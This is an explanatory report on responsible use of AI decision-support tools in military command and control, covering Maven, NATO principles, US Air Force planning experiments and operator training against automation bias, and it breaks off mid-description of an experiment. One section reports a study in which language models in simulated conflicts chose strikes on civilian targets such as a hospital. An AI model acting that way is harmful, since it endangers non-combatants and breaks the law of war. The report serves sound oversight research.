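# Responsible use of AI in military command and control: the practices and their transfer between allies

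## What AI does in command and control, and what responsible use requires

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes it as the way commanders plan, make and carry out decisions and then track the consequences. The commander's staff does most of the daily work. Intelligence officers gather information, planners prepare options, lawyers advise on them, and other officers turn the commander's choice into orders.

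Armed forces now use AI decision-support systems for parts of command and control. These systems analyse data or recommend actions to a human, who decides. The commander remains legally and professionally answerable for the result, so responsible use depends on practices that keep the human informed enough to answer for it: limits on where a system may operate, operator training, interface design, checks on outputs, decision records and named responsible officers. Allies fight together and often share software, so a practice that works in one force interests the others. Transfer means one military adopting a practice developed in another, with whatever changes that requires.

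### One decision, from sensor to order

The best-documented system of this kind is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense set up in 2017 to help analysts with drone video. Before Maven, people had watched such footage by eye, and by 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of it, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, then developed the software for targeting through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps's first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of headquarters for operations, had licences, and NATO had its own version. That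 version reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability in June 2026.

Suppose a corps is defending a river line and its commander wants to find the enemy guns on the far side. A satellite takes an optical or radar image of the area. Computer-vision software then marks shapes in the image that resemble the kinds of object it has learned to detect, such as towed artillery, missile launchers, radars and ships. In the 18th Airborne Corps, the whole staff sees these detections in real time as a layer in Maven, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

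Staff need other sources to make sense of a detection, which is only a mark on a picture. Maven also takes in drone video, infrared and multispectral readings, and geolocation tags, and shows them on one map with the positions of friendly forces. Combining sources this way is called data fusion. Nadibaidze and colleagues, drawing on press accounts up to September 2024, report that yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets and blue boxes outline no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. Marking no-strike zones protects buildings only if the underlying data are complete and current.

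An analyst now judges whether the shape highlighted in the image is a howitzer, a decoy or a lorry. If it looks like a howitzer, the analyst can make a target nomination, which is a proposal to consider an object or person for attack. Some systems generate nominations themselves. The staff then determines each target's location, removes anything it may not lawfully strike, ranks the rest and assigns each target to a firing unit. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a history of Maven based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, describes how the software sends the request digitally from the analyst to the officer who chooses targets, then to the guns, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Without the software, soldiers do each step by hand, which leaves many chances for error.

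Before a corps issues an order, it chooses between courses of action, which are complete options such as shelling the enemy's guns tonight, asking for aircraft in the morning, or leaving the guns alone and watching where their ammunition comes from. Software can already match weapons to targets, and companies advertise large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that write and criticise courses of action. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) describes proposals for systems that would also estimate how likely an option is to succeed. Such estimates deserve much less trust than a calculation of where a shell will land, because they depend on how an enemy commander reacts, which no known physical law predicts. The paper notes that few tactical or operational models without a basis in physics have ever been adequately validated.

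The last step is issuing the order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include automating this step among the six functions that define an AI decision-support system: once the human has decided, the software writes a correctly formatted order and sends it to the unit concerned. (The other five are taking in data, generating insights for each user, letting users build their own displays, sharing one body of knowledge, and connecting directly to existing systems.) They would like similar software for the joint air tasking cycle, which plans each day's air sorties and now needs 72 hours of lead time. The tool they describe does not exist yet. The main obstacle they found was access to data, much of which is in the slides and spreadsheets of individual units.

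The gain in speed can be very large. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. That comparison measures efficiency, not how many of the chosen targets were the right ones. The director of the US agency that now runs Maven has claimed that its models detect and track objects at least as accurately as people do, but Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that they could not independently verify such accounts.

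Army leaders want to go faster still. Probasco describes their aim as a thousand high-quality decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If a single cell of twenty people made all of these decisions, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Why a human who decides may exercise little judgement

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. An AI decision-support system gives its output to a person, who must act before anything happens. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to a presumption that such software leaves the human decision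 intact, and they think the presumption is wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt it. By the time the commander considers the howitzer, software has picked it out of the image, an analyst has confirmed it and other officers have put it on a list. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. The commander chooses among the options left by earlier steps and cannot weigh what those steps left out. AI systems may also use one another's outputs, so that an early error looks like an established fact by the time it reaches the commander. Under time pressure, the commander may approve targets without really assessing them.

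Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to flag, makes this worse. An officer makes the first mistake by approving a yellow box around a farm lorry, and the second by never looking at the unmarked corner of the image, where a second howitzer or a column of refugees stands. The second is harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts a check. Probasco and colleagues define automation bias only as the first mistake, trusting the system even against the evidence of one's own senses, and they point to cases involving the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems.

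The software need not weaken judgement, and Probasco and colleagues allow that it might help people decide better under stress, when the quantity of data would otherwise overwhelm them. Much depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. A staff that finds the guns in ten minutes instead of three hours can use the extra time to check who else is near them, or it can move on to the next target. Probasco and colleagues warn of the pressure to "do more with less", and the goal of a thousand decisions an hour suggests that this pressure favours moving on. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI could cut processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but leaving the final decision to a human is reassuring only if that human still has time to think.

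So the presence of a human is a poor test, and researchers have looked for a better one. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit of practices from the University of Southern Denmark, uses the idea of human agency and defines it as a capacity with three parts:

1. to understand a system's functions and effects in the relevant context, and reasonably foresee them;
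2. to deliberate and decide on suitable actions in time;
3. to act in a way that can affect how the system operates or what its users do with it.

The officer with the howitzer on the screen needs all of these. An officer who knows that the software confuses howitzers with farm machinery but has only a minute to decide lacks the second, and one who has the knowledge and the time but no authority to halt the request lacks the third. Some of the experts the project consulted said the definition seemed to concern only the moment of use. Yet most of their own suggestions concerned much earlier stages, and one warned that "at the use stage, it might be too late". By then engineers have chosen the training data and designed the screen, and the officer can only work with the result.

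### Six principles, and what they leave open

NATO addresses these concerns in general terms through six Principles of Responsible Use, which allied defence ministers adopted in October 2021 with the alliance's first AI strategy. The right-hand column below gives one question that each principle leaves for the corps on the river to answer.

| Principle | Plain meaning | A question still open |
|---|---|---|
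| Lawfulness | Forces develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict. | At what point does a lawyer look at the nomination? |
| Responsibility and accountability | People apply judgement and care, and identifiable humans answer for the outcome. | Who answers for a wrong detection: the analyst, the commander, or whoever approved the software? |
| Explainability and traceability | People can understand the system well enough for their task and can review its methods and sources. | What does the unit store about each nomination, and for how long? |
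| Reliability | The system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life. | How many missed howitzers are too many, and in what weather? |
| Governability | People use the system for its intended functions, can detect unintended effects, and can disengage it or switch it off. | How does the staff work in the hour after someone switches it off? |
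| Bias mitigation | Developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data. | Which vehicles, landscapes or populations do the training data leave out? |

Two armies could endorse all six principles and still answer every question differently, because the principles describe results. A practice is something a particular person does at a particular time, and somebody else can check whether it happened.

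Governability is an example of how much work lies between the two. In the AutoPractices Project's toolkit, planners decide how much human intervention each level of risk requires before anyone builds the system. They can use cross-checks on outputs, limits on the speed of decision-making, and ways to override or deactivate the system. Designers then build an interface that makes errors visible. Testers try it out, instructors teach operators to recognise when the system is not working as planned, and units tell the testers what they see in use. If anyone skips a step, operators may still be able to deactivate the system, but they will not know when to do so.

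The project's team does not expect governments to provide such detail soon. International talks on military AI have moved slowly and become caught up in geopolitical rivalry. Meanwhile, armed forces use the technology every day, and their practices determine what counts as enough human control. The team thinks, drawing on earlier research into air-defence systems and loitering munitions, that these practices currently lead towards accepting a reduced form of it.

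### Two catalogues of practices

The AutoPractices team set out to collect better practices from people who know the work. The European Research Council funded the project, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) collaborated on the publication. The 49 participants were political and ethical specialists, engineers, lawyers, military experts and members of civil society. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years.

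From October 2024 to March 2025, the team circulated a survey of optional, open-ended questions and held interviews adapted to each person's field. It sorted the answers into a draft "map" under eight themes. At two workshops in May and June 2025, one online and one in Odense, participants discussed the map and worked through a scenario about people and AI systems working together. The team then wrote the toolkit, sent it to the 21 workshop participants for comment, revised it, and published it in January 2026.

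The result follows a military AI system through nine lifecycle stages, which the team took from a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body. The stages are the time before development, research, procurement, testing, training, political and strategic considerations, operational command, tactical use, and review or retirement. The overview table has 54 entries, several of which recur across stages, and marks which parts of human agency each entry supports. Eleven entries belong to the time before development, and six to operational command and tactical use combined. The team keeps all of them separate from legal duties, such as a state's legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which bind the states concerned regardless of whether they are considered good practice.

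The other catalogue is the 2025 report by Probasco and three colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It addresses commanders directly. The researchers surveyed available systems, most of them American, and reviewed research on how such systems fail. From this they drew up questions about a system's scope, data and interaction with people. They acknowledge that they lacked exact information about how the systems in their examples work.

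CSET makes five recommendations. Commanders should set the time, place and context in which a system may operate. Operators should train, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly and appoint a responsible AI officer, and that officer should document incidents and harms. Several of these recommendations draw on existing military routines such as mishap reporting. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, presents the safety concerns to an academic audience.

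Such lists deserve some weight because people who have run targeting cells, advised on strikes or tested software know where things go wrong and can tell whether a proposed step would fit into a headquarters' working day. A weak point that officers, lawyers and engineers all name is probably real. The two catalogues agree on a good deal, including training, repeated testing, written records and limits on use. Their agreement adds some support, but less than two independent measurements would, because both groups belong to the same policy debate.

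Expert agreement cannot show that a practice works. Testing whether training on automation bias reduces the number of wrong nominations that officers approve would require giving trained and untrained officers the same cases, or counting a unit's errors before and after the training. Neither project ran such a comparison. In its survey, the AutoPractices team asked which activities help to secure human agency, so participants who thought a popular measure was useless, or too slow for combat, had less occasion to say so. The method included no vote on individual practices, 28 of the 49 participants were not on the list for the final draft, and the team notes that the toolkit does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. The toolkit also assumes that the people using the system intend to obey the law.

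There is some evidence outside these catalogues, because many of the practices are older than military AI. Air forces have long investigated mishaps, and the toolkit's proposal to collect data during use is modelled on civil aviation's "black box". How much that experience applies to AI depends on whether AI systems fail in ways the older routines would catch. An investigator can usually establish that an engine stopped, but would find it harder to show, weeks later, that an officer glanced at a yellow box without really considering it.

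## Deciding where an AI system may be used: scope, testing and authorisation

The earliest safeguard is deciding where and when a force may use an AI system, because an investigation after a strike comes too late for the people it hit. Before the system goes into service, the staff defines its task, classifies its role in the use of force, assesses the risk and tests it with the people who will use it. A commander then relies on this information to authorise the system for a stated time, place and purpose. CSET puts this authorisation first among its recommendations to commanders.

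### From a defined task to an authorisation

"Find the enemy's artillery" is too loose a task to test. The corps on the river could instead define the task as marking possible towed howitzers in daylight satellite images of the far bank for an analyst to examine. Testers would then know which images to collect and what counts as a mistake. One example of a tight scope, from Probasco and colleagues, is software that works out which ground a sniper can see from a given point. At the other extreme, they describe early demonstrations of language models as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts about a country, generates courses of action and sends commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They worry that a system that chats like a companion encourages operators to try tasks that nobody has tested it on, though they do not object to language models as such.

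The staff next classifies what an output leads to. The same mark on an image could lead to a drone flight for a closer look, a target nomination or a proposed engagement sent to a gun battery, and a human decides in every case. Colonel John Ohlund directs the US Air Force team for the Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect Air Force and Space Force operations. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he explains that a human "in the loop" helps to build the decision, whereas a human "on the loop" makes final choices among recommendations that the computer has already sorted and ranked. His team has mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control to work out what people and machines should each do at every point. Classifying in such detail lets a force allow software at some decision points and refuse it at others.

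The risk depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and whether anyone would have time to catch it. A false detection that diverts a drone wastes half an hour, but the same error could get a farmer killed if it is passed to the artillery. Armed forces already require more senior approval as the expected harm rises. US planners estimate a strike's non-combatant casualty value, which is the number of civilian casualties they expect from it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008 a proposed urban strike with a value of 35 could be referred as high as the Secretary of Defense for approval. A force could set similar approval levels for software. A battalion commander might authorise a detector that guides drones, while only the corps commander could authorise one used to help nominate targets.

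The headquarters will rely on its operators as well as the software, so testing needs to cover both. CSET treats the operator and the system as one team, whose abilities and limits depend on the setting. The corps's own analysts therefore need to take part in the tests, working at their normal pace and with the screens they will have in the field. The results contribute to assurance, which is an evidence-based argument for how much confidence a system deserves in a stated use. A named person has to accept that argument before the commander signs the authorisation.

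The authorisation itself can be short. For the river, it might have these terms:

| Term | Example | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark possible towed howitzers for an analyst to examine | The staff wants to use the marks to rank targets |
| Place | The far bank, up to 30 km from the river | The corps crosses the river or moves to another front |
| Time | 72 hours from 06:00 | The period ends |
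| Conditions | Daylight optical images without snow | Snow falls, or the enemy brings in a new kind of decoy |
| Version | The version that the corps's analysts tested | The supplier updates the software |
| Exclusion | No target nomination without a second source | The staff asks the corps commander for an exception |
| Fallback | Analysts search the images by eye and process fewer targets an hour | A rehearsal shows that they cannot keep up |

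### Questions about scope and data

To fill in such a table, the staff has to know where the system is likely to fail. CSET's questions for commanders cover how well people understand the system's scope and whether its training data support its conclusions.

Context shift, a meaningful difference between the conditions a system learned from and those in which people use it, is a common cause of failure. Probasco and colleagues illustrate it with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model that learned from pictures of Houston might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. Conditions can also change while a system stays in the same place. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The corps's detector could fail because the corps moves to another river or because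 the enemy starts covering its guns with a new kind of net. Operators cannot always see that performance has dropped.

It also matters whether the system predicts physical events, such as the path of a ballistic missile, or human decisions. Whether the enemy will pull its guns back tonight depends on a choice its commander may not have made yet. Even the weather, which obeys physical laws and has long records, can be predicted reliably only about a week ahead. More data cannot remove all of this uncertainty, just as a thousand tosses can make us confident that a coin is fair without helping us predict the next toss.

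A commander could therefore authorise software to calculate a shell's flight but not to estimate the probability that the enemy will retreat. Probasco and colleagues note that campaign models, which simulate whole military campaigns, are weakly validated, but that planners still use them to help structure decisions and challenge their own assumptions. An authorisation can permit these uses of a campaign model but exclude forecasting.

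Combat data are also scarce. A model that estimates an opposed river crossing's chances of success can learn from only a handful of modern cases, fought with different weapons over different ground. CSET suggests that traditional intelligence methods may be more valuable here, since analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the context. Deception or the location of sensors may also skew the existing data. If the corps's drones fly mainly along roads, its records will show guns mainly near roads, and software that learns from those records will keep sending the drones there.

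### A benchmark of language models in simulated crises

Large language models are hard to scope because they will attempt almost any task. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1) choose targets. All three companies had contracts with the US Department of Defense.

Each simulation was an invented air conflict between six anonymous nations, all played by a single model over 14 turns. On each turn, every nation could choose three actions from a menu of 30, and a further prompt summarised the consequences before the next turn. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. The rest ranged from diplomatic messages to cyber operations.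 Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

Drinkall sorted the targets into categories beforehand and counted the strikes in each. No panel of lawyers or officers judged the choices. Each dual-use and civilian target also had a casualty figure, the average from three real attacks in the past ten years. The figure was 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

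| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Expected casualties per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | The same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models struck civilian targets, and the expected harm per strike rose as the crisis went on. Six nations with three actions on each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions in a run, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 percent of the time. Failures this rare are easy to miss in testing. A tester who ran Gemini-2.5 once would have had about a five in six chance of seeing no civilian strike.

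The choice of model made more difference than the region. LLaMA-3.1 made almost four times as many civilian strikes per run as Gemini-2.5, a difference that remained significant after Drinkall corrected for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o's count did not differ significantly from either. The region had no significant effect on civilian strikes, although Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 hit dual-use targets more often in some regions than in others. Drinkall concludes that a force choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

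The percentages are not a reliable guide to what a headquarters would see. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline, so nobody knows how officers would have scored. The models played whole governments instead of advising a staff, and they were ordinary commercial versions that their makers have since replaced. The study's fixed categories also simplify the law. A commercial airport always counted as civilian, but in a real war its status would depend partly on whether the enemy was flying combat aircraft from it. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept, and it is most useful as a method. A force could replace the menu with actions from its own operations and repeat the test on each model it considers.

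### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has tested a narrower job with operators. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one planning function, and battle managers try them. The first event, in April 2025, covered identifying which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given object. DASH 2, that summer, covered matching weapons to targets, and DASH 3, in September, covered complete courses of action.

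In DASH 2, evaluators compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, and an officer spending one minute on each would need 100 hours to review one company's output. In practice, the officer would have to let software rank the solutions, so the ranking needs testing too.

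Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same programme, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not accounting for which sensor suited particular weather, and Claude attributed them to the tools having been built in two weeks. His account and the official one can both be true if the human plans were often wrong too.

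In DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked with tools from six companies and one military team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that the tools could generate courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce.

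Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither account explains what made a plan viable, how many plans the evaluators scored or whether they knew which came from a machine. Because the Air Force was also looking for tools to buy, scores from an outside panel would have been more credible.

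The comparison also favoured the software. It set the best of several tools against typical human performance, on problems that Ohlund's team had deliberately chosen from outside the operators' normal training. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Under time pressure, participants had to absorb about 20 pages of documents and work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The tools received the same documents, but the company behind the best one had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. DASH 3 is thus good evidence that software with well-prepared data can beat overloaded people on unfamiliar problems, but it does not show how the same software would compare with experienced planners doing familiar work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools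 was ready for operations, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The simulation could not fully handle weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The experiment therefore does not show whether the tools still make the kind of mistake that Claude described. The Air Force's reported results are also incomplete. In a tender notice on BidNet Direct, it planned to measure speed, errors, how many decision opportunities the human-machine team missed and how confident the operators were, but Henley gives figures only for speed and validity. The validity figure covers the machine's suggestions, so it is little evidence of whether operators would have noticed the 3 percent that were wrong.

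A larger experiment in May 2026 linked tools for all three functions. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analysed, and he reported early trends in speed but no accuracy figures (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Accuracy matters even more when one tool's output becomes the next tool's input. If three linked tools are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, the chain is right only about 73 percent of the time. The operators also evaluated the tools with the developers sitting directly behind them, an arrangement that helps find faults quickly but is poorly suited to impartial scoring.

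### Putting limits into orders, and testing again

Test results protect people only if someone issues orders based on them. A military directive is a standing policy for a whole force, so it suits requirements that should hold everywhere. A ministry could use one to require that any software contributing to target nominations pass a test with its intended users. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Directive 3000.09 leaves out AI decision-support systems, so it does not set this requirement for US forces.

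Rules of engagement are well suited to limits that change with the operation. Governments and commanders use them to set out when, where and against whom their forces may use force. The corps's rules could forbid firing within 500 metres of a village based on a software detection alone. During a ceasefire, they could restrict the detector to warning of an attack. Commanders can normally tighten the rules they receive but need higher approval to loosen them, and the same arrangement would work for software. A brigade could switch the detector off on its own authority, but would have to ask the corps before using it over a wider area.

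The software also has to adapt when the rules of engagement change, or it will go on recommending strikes that the staff are no longer allowed to carry out. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH event in which the rules changed in real time, but gives no figures for how well the tools adapted.

A model update should trigger a new test because small changes can have large effects. In DASH 2, the organisers found that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Another adjustment could lower it just as far, and the operators might not notice. In the May 2026 experiment, the screen looked the same whichever company's software was running, which is convenient for operators but removes an obvious sign that the software has changed. If the authorisation is valid only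 for a named version, the staff has to test the new one before using it.

A new theatre or a new source of data also calls for a new test, because of context shift. The Air Force intends to move successful tools from its unclassified trials to classified networks. The data there will differ from the stand-ins used in Las Vegas, so the 97 percent figure cannot be assumed to hold, either for the Air Force or for an ally that wants to rely on it. The new test need not repeat everything. The corps could keep a fixed set of images from earlier tests, add some from the new area and check whether the error rate has changed. As part of the regular certification that CSET recommends, units would share performance figures with data scientists and test experts, which could reveal a decline between updates.

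### What happens when war outruns the limits

Critics can object that nobody can write such limits in advance, because a commander who signs an authorisation does not know what the enemy will do days later. A ban on using the detector in snow, for example, could leave the corps without it on the night of an attack. DASH 3 gives this objection some support, because people produced viable plans less than half the time when the problems were unfamiliar, and strict limits would rule out the software in those same situations.

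However, DASH 3 tested only a limited kind of surprise. The scenario was new to both the tools and the operators, but they had received tables beforehand describing the missiles and jammers, including how likely each was to defeat a given target. In a real surprise, those tables may be wrong, and the published results do not cover that case. The objection is still a good one against rigid limits, so the practical question is how to allow changes to the limits while keeping them in force.

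One answer is to make the conditions of use adjustable. CSET advises commanders to prepare their forces to change a system's settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. With a detector, the obvious setting to change is the threshold, the score above which the software marks an object. Suppose a low threshold marks 95 of 100 howitzers but also 300 lorries by mistake, and a high one marks 70 howitzers and 20 lorries. A corps under bombardment might use the low threshold to decide where to send its drones, and the high one to select targets near a town. Both settings need testing beforehand, because otherwise the commander would be guessing at their error rates. In combat, commanders will mostly be under pressure to find more targets, so it makes sense to set a minimum threshold that only a higher headquarters can lower.

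An expiry date deals with gradual change. If the authorisation lapses after 72 hours, someone has to reassess the situation before the staff can keep using the system. Tired staff may copy out the old terms, but this is harder if each renewal requires a count of the errors since the last one.

The staff also needs a way to work without the software, which is the hardest of these measures to maintain. A targeting cell of 20 people that does the work of 2,000 cannot return to the old method when the system is switched off, because the other 1,980 people are no longer there. It will have to handle fewer targets and choose them more carefully, and it needs to have rehearsed this. Otherwise the commander will have good reason to be afraid of switching the system off, despite having the authority to do so.

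## Training and qualifying operators and commanders

An authorisation works only if staff are trained to follow its terms. For example, an analyst who has never seen the detector fail in snow has little reason to stop using it when it starts to snow.

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but each state has to work out its own syllabus.

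### What a course should contain

A course for the corps on the river would begin with the limits of the detector, which was tested only on snow-free daylight images of one river bank. Trainees would then learn its error rates and study real images on which it went wrong. Those images should include howitzers that it missed, because analysts who had studied only false detections would be unprepared to look for howitzers that the detector hadn't marked.

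Analysts also need practice at contradicting the system. An instructor could label a farm lorry as a howitzer, tell the trainee that a gun battery is waiting for the location, and see whether the trainee holds the request. The difficulty may be social, since a junior analyst has to make a senior officer wait because of a doubt. The toolkit from the AutoPractices Project recommends exercises with edge cases, ambiguous cases and outright system failures. It also recommends teaching people to recognise a hacked or jammed system and to understand how several AI systems pass information to one another.

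Staged failures become more important as the software improves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 correct marks in a row has learned that checking is a waste of time, and only an exercise can safely teach the analyst to keep checking.

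The course ends with fallback training, in which the commander finds out how many targets the headquarters can handle without the software. The toolkit includes backup measures in operator training and recommends that forces adapt the training whenever the system changes.

### Why error rates have to be taught

Suppose the detector examines 10,000 objects along the river, of which 100 are howitzers. It marks 95 percent of the howitzers and wrongly marks 2 percent of everything else. That gives 95 correct marks and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the marks are right. An officer who hears only the two percentages might expect nearly all of them to be right.

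The detector marks 95 of the 100 howitzers and 198 of the 9,900 other objects, or 2 percent. About a third of its 293 marks are therefore correct. The 95 percent is the chance that the detector marks a howitzer. The officer needs to know the chance that a marked object is a howitzer, which depends heavily on how many howitzers are there.

| Howitzers among 10,000 objects | Correct marks | False marks | Missed howitzers | Share of marks that are correct |
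|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 200 | 0 or 1 | about 5% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Analysts who train on an exercise area packed with enemy guns will therefore learn to trust it far more than they should on a quiet front. For nine in ten marks to be correct in the middle row, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

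The US Army's Patriot air-defence system faced a far greater imbalance in Iraq in 2003. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties, in the first 30 days of combat. If a system had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four for every real attack.

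### Different jobs, different training

Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for operators, commanders and technical staff to be trained. In a headquarters, the staff officers between the operator and the commander need their own course, because they combine the outputs and decide how much time each check gets. The table shows how the corps might divide the material.

| Role | What the person needs to know | What the person practises |
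|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the detector's typical mistakes look like on the screen | Holding a request, searching unmarked areas, working when tired |
| Staff officer | Which outputs come from the same underlying data, and how long a proper check takes | Tracing a nomination back to its sources, finding extra analysts or slowing the flow |
| Commander | How many wrong nominations to expect at the current settings | Asking for that number, refusing a plan, withdrawing the authorisation |

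Staff officers have to work out how many analysts are needed to check the marks. At one minute per mark, one analyst needs almost five hours to check 293 marks. If the commander wants the list in an hour, the staff officer needs five analysts or has to say that some marks will go unchecked. Staff officers also have to know that two software products using the same satellite image do not count as two sources.

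The AutoPractices toolkit calls training on how people interact with AI particularly vital for senior decision-makers. Senior officers rarely use the software themselves, but they set the pace for the analysts who do, and an analyst cannot spend two minutes on a mark if the commander has allowed only one.

### Examinations and unit certification

CSET recommends operator examinations and regular unit certification, which would check whether the training has worked. A unit can fail even if all its members have passed their examinations, because its analysts may be new to one another or the supplier may have changed the software since they qualified.

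Two civilian cases show the risk of changing software without requalifying the people who use it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, after US regulators had found that its Autopilot did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. Tesla sent out a software update with extra alerts and a written summary that drivers could ignore, but required no training. Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could move the aircraft's controls, and did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed they would. The paper recommends qualification standards and, where appropriate, requalification.

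A useful examination includes many wrong outputs. An analyst who approves one false mark in ten has about a 35 percent chance of making no mistakes on a test with ten false marks, and about a 4 percent chance on a test with 30. The examiners should also count the howitzers that a candidate wrongly rejects, because otherwise candidates could pass by rejecting everything. The test should also include some howitzers that the software has missed.

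Even in a well-designed examination, candidates know they are being tested and look more carefully than they would at four in the morning in the third week of a campaign. A unit certification can come closer to real conditions by running for several days, with the unit's own commander setting the pace. In wartime, qualified operators will become casualties or move to other posts, and there will be pressure to waive both checks. A headquarters that has trained only as many analysts as it needs will soon be using unqualified ones.

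### Experiments on identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and received immediate feedback.

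Ten test rounds followed. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft from a picture that hid some of its features. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

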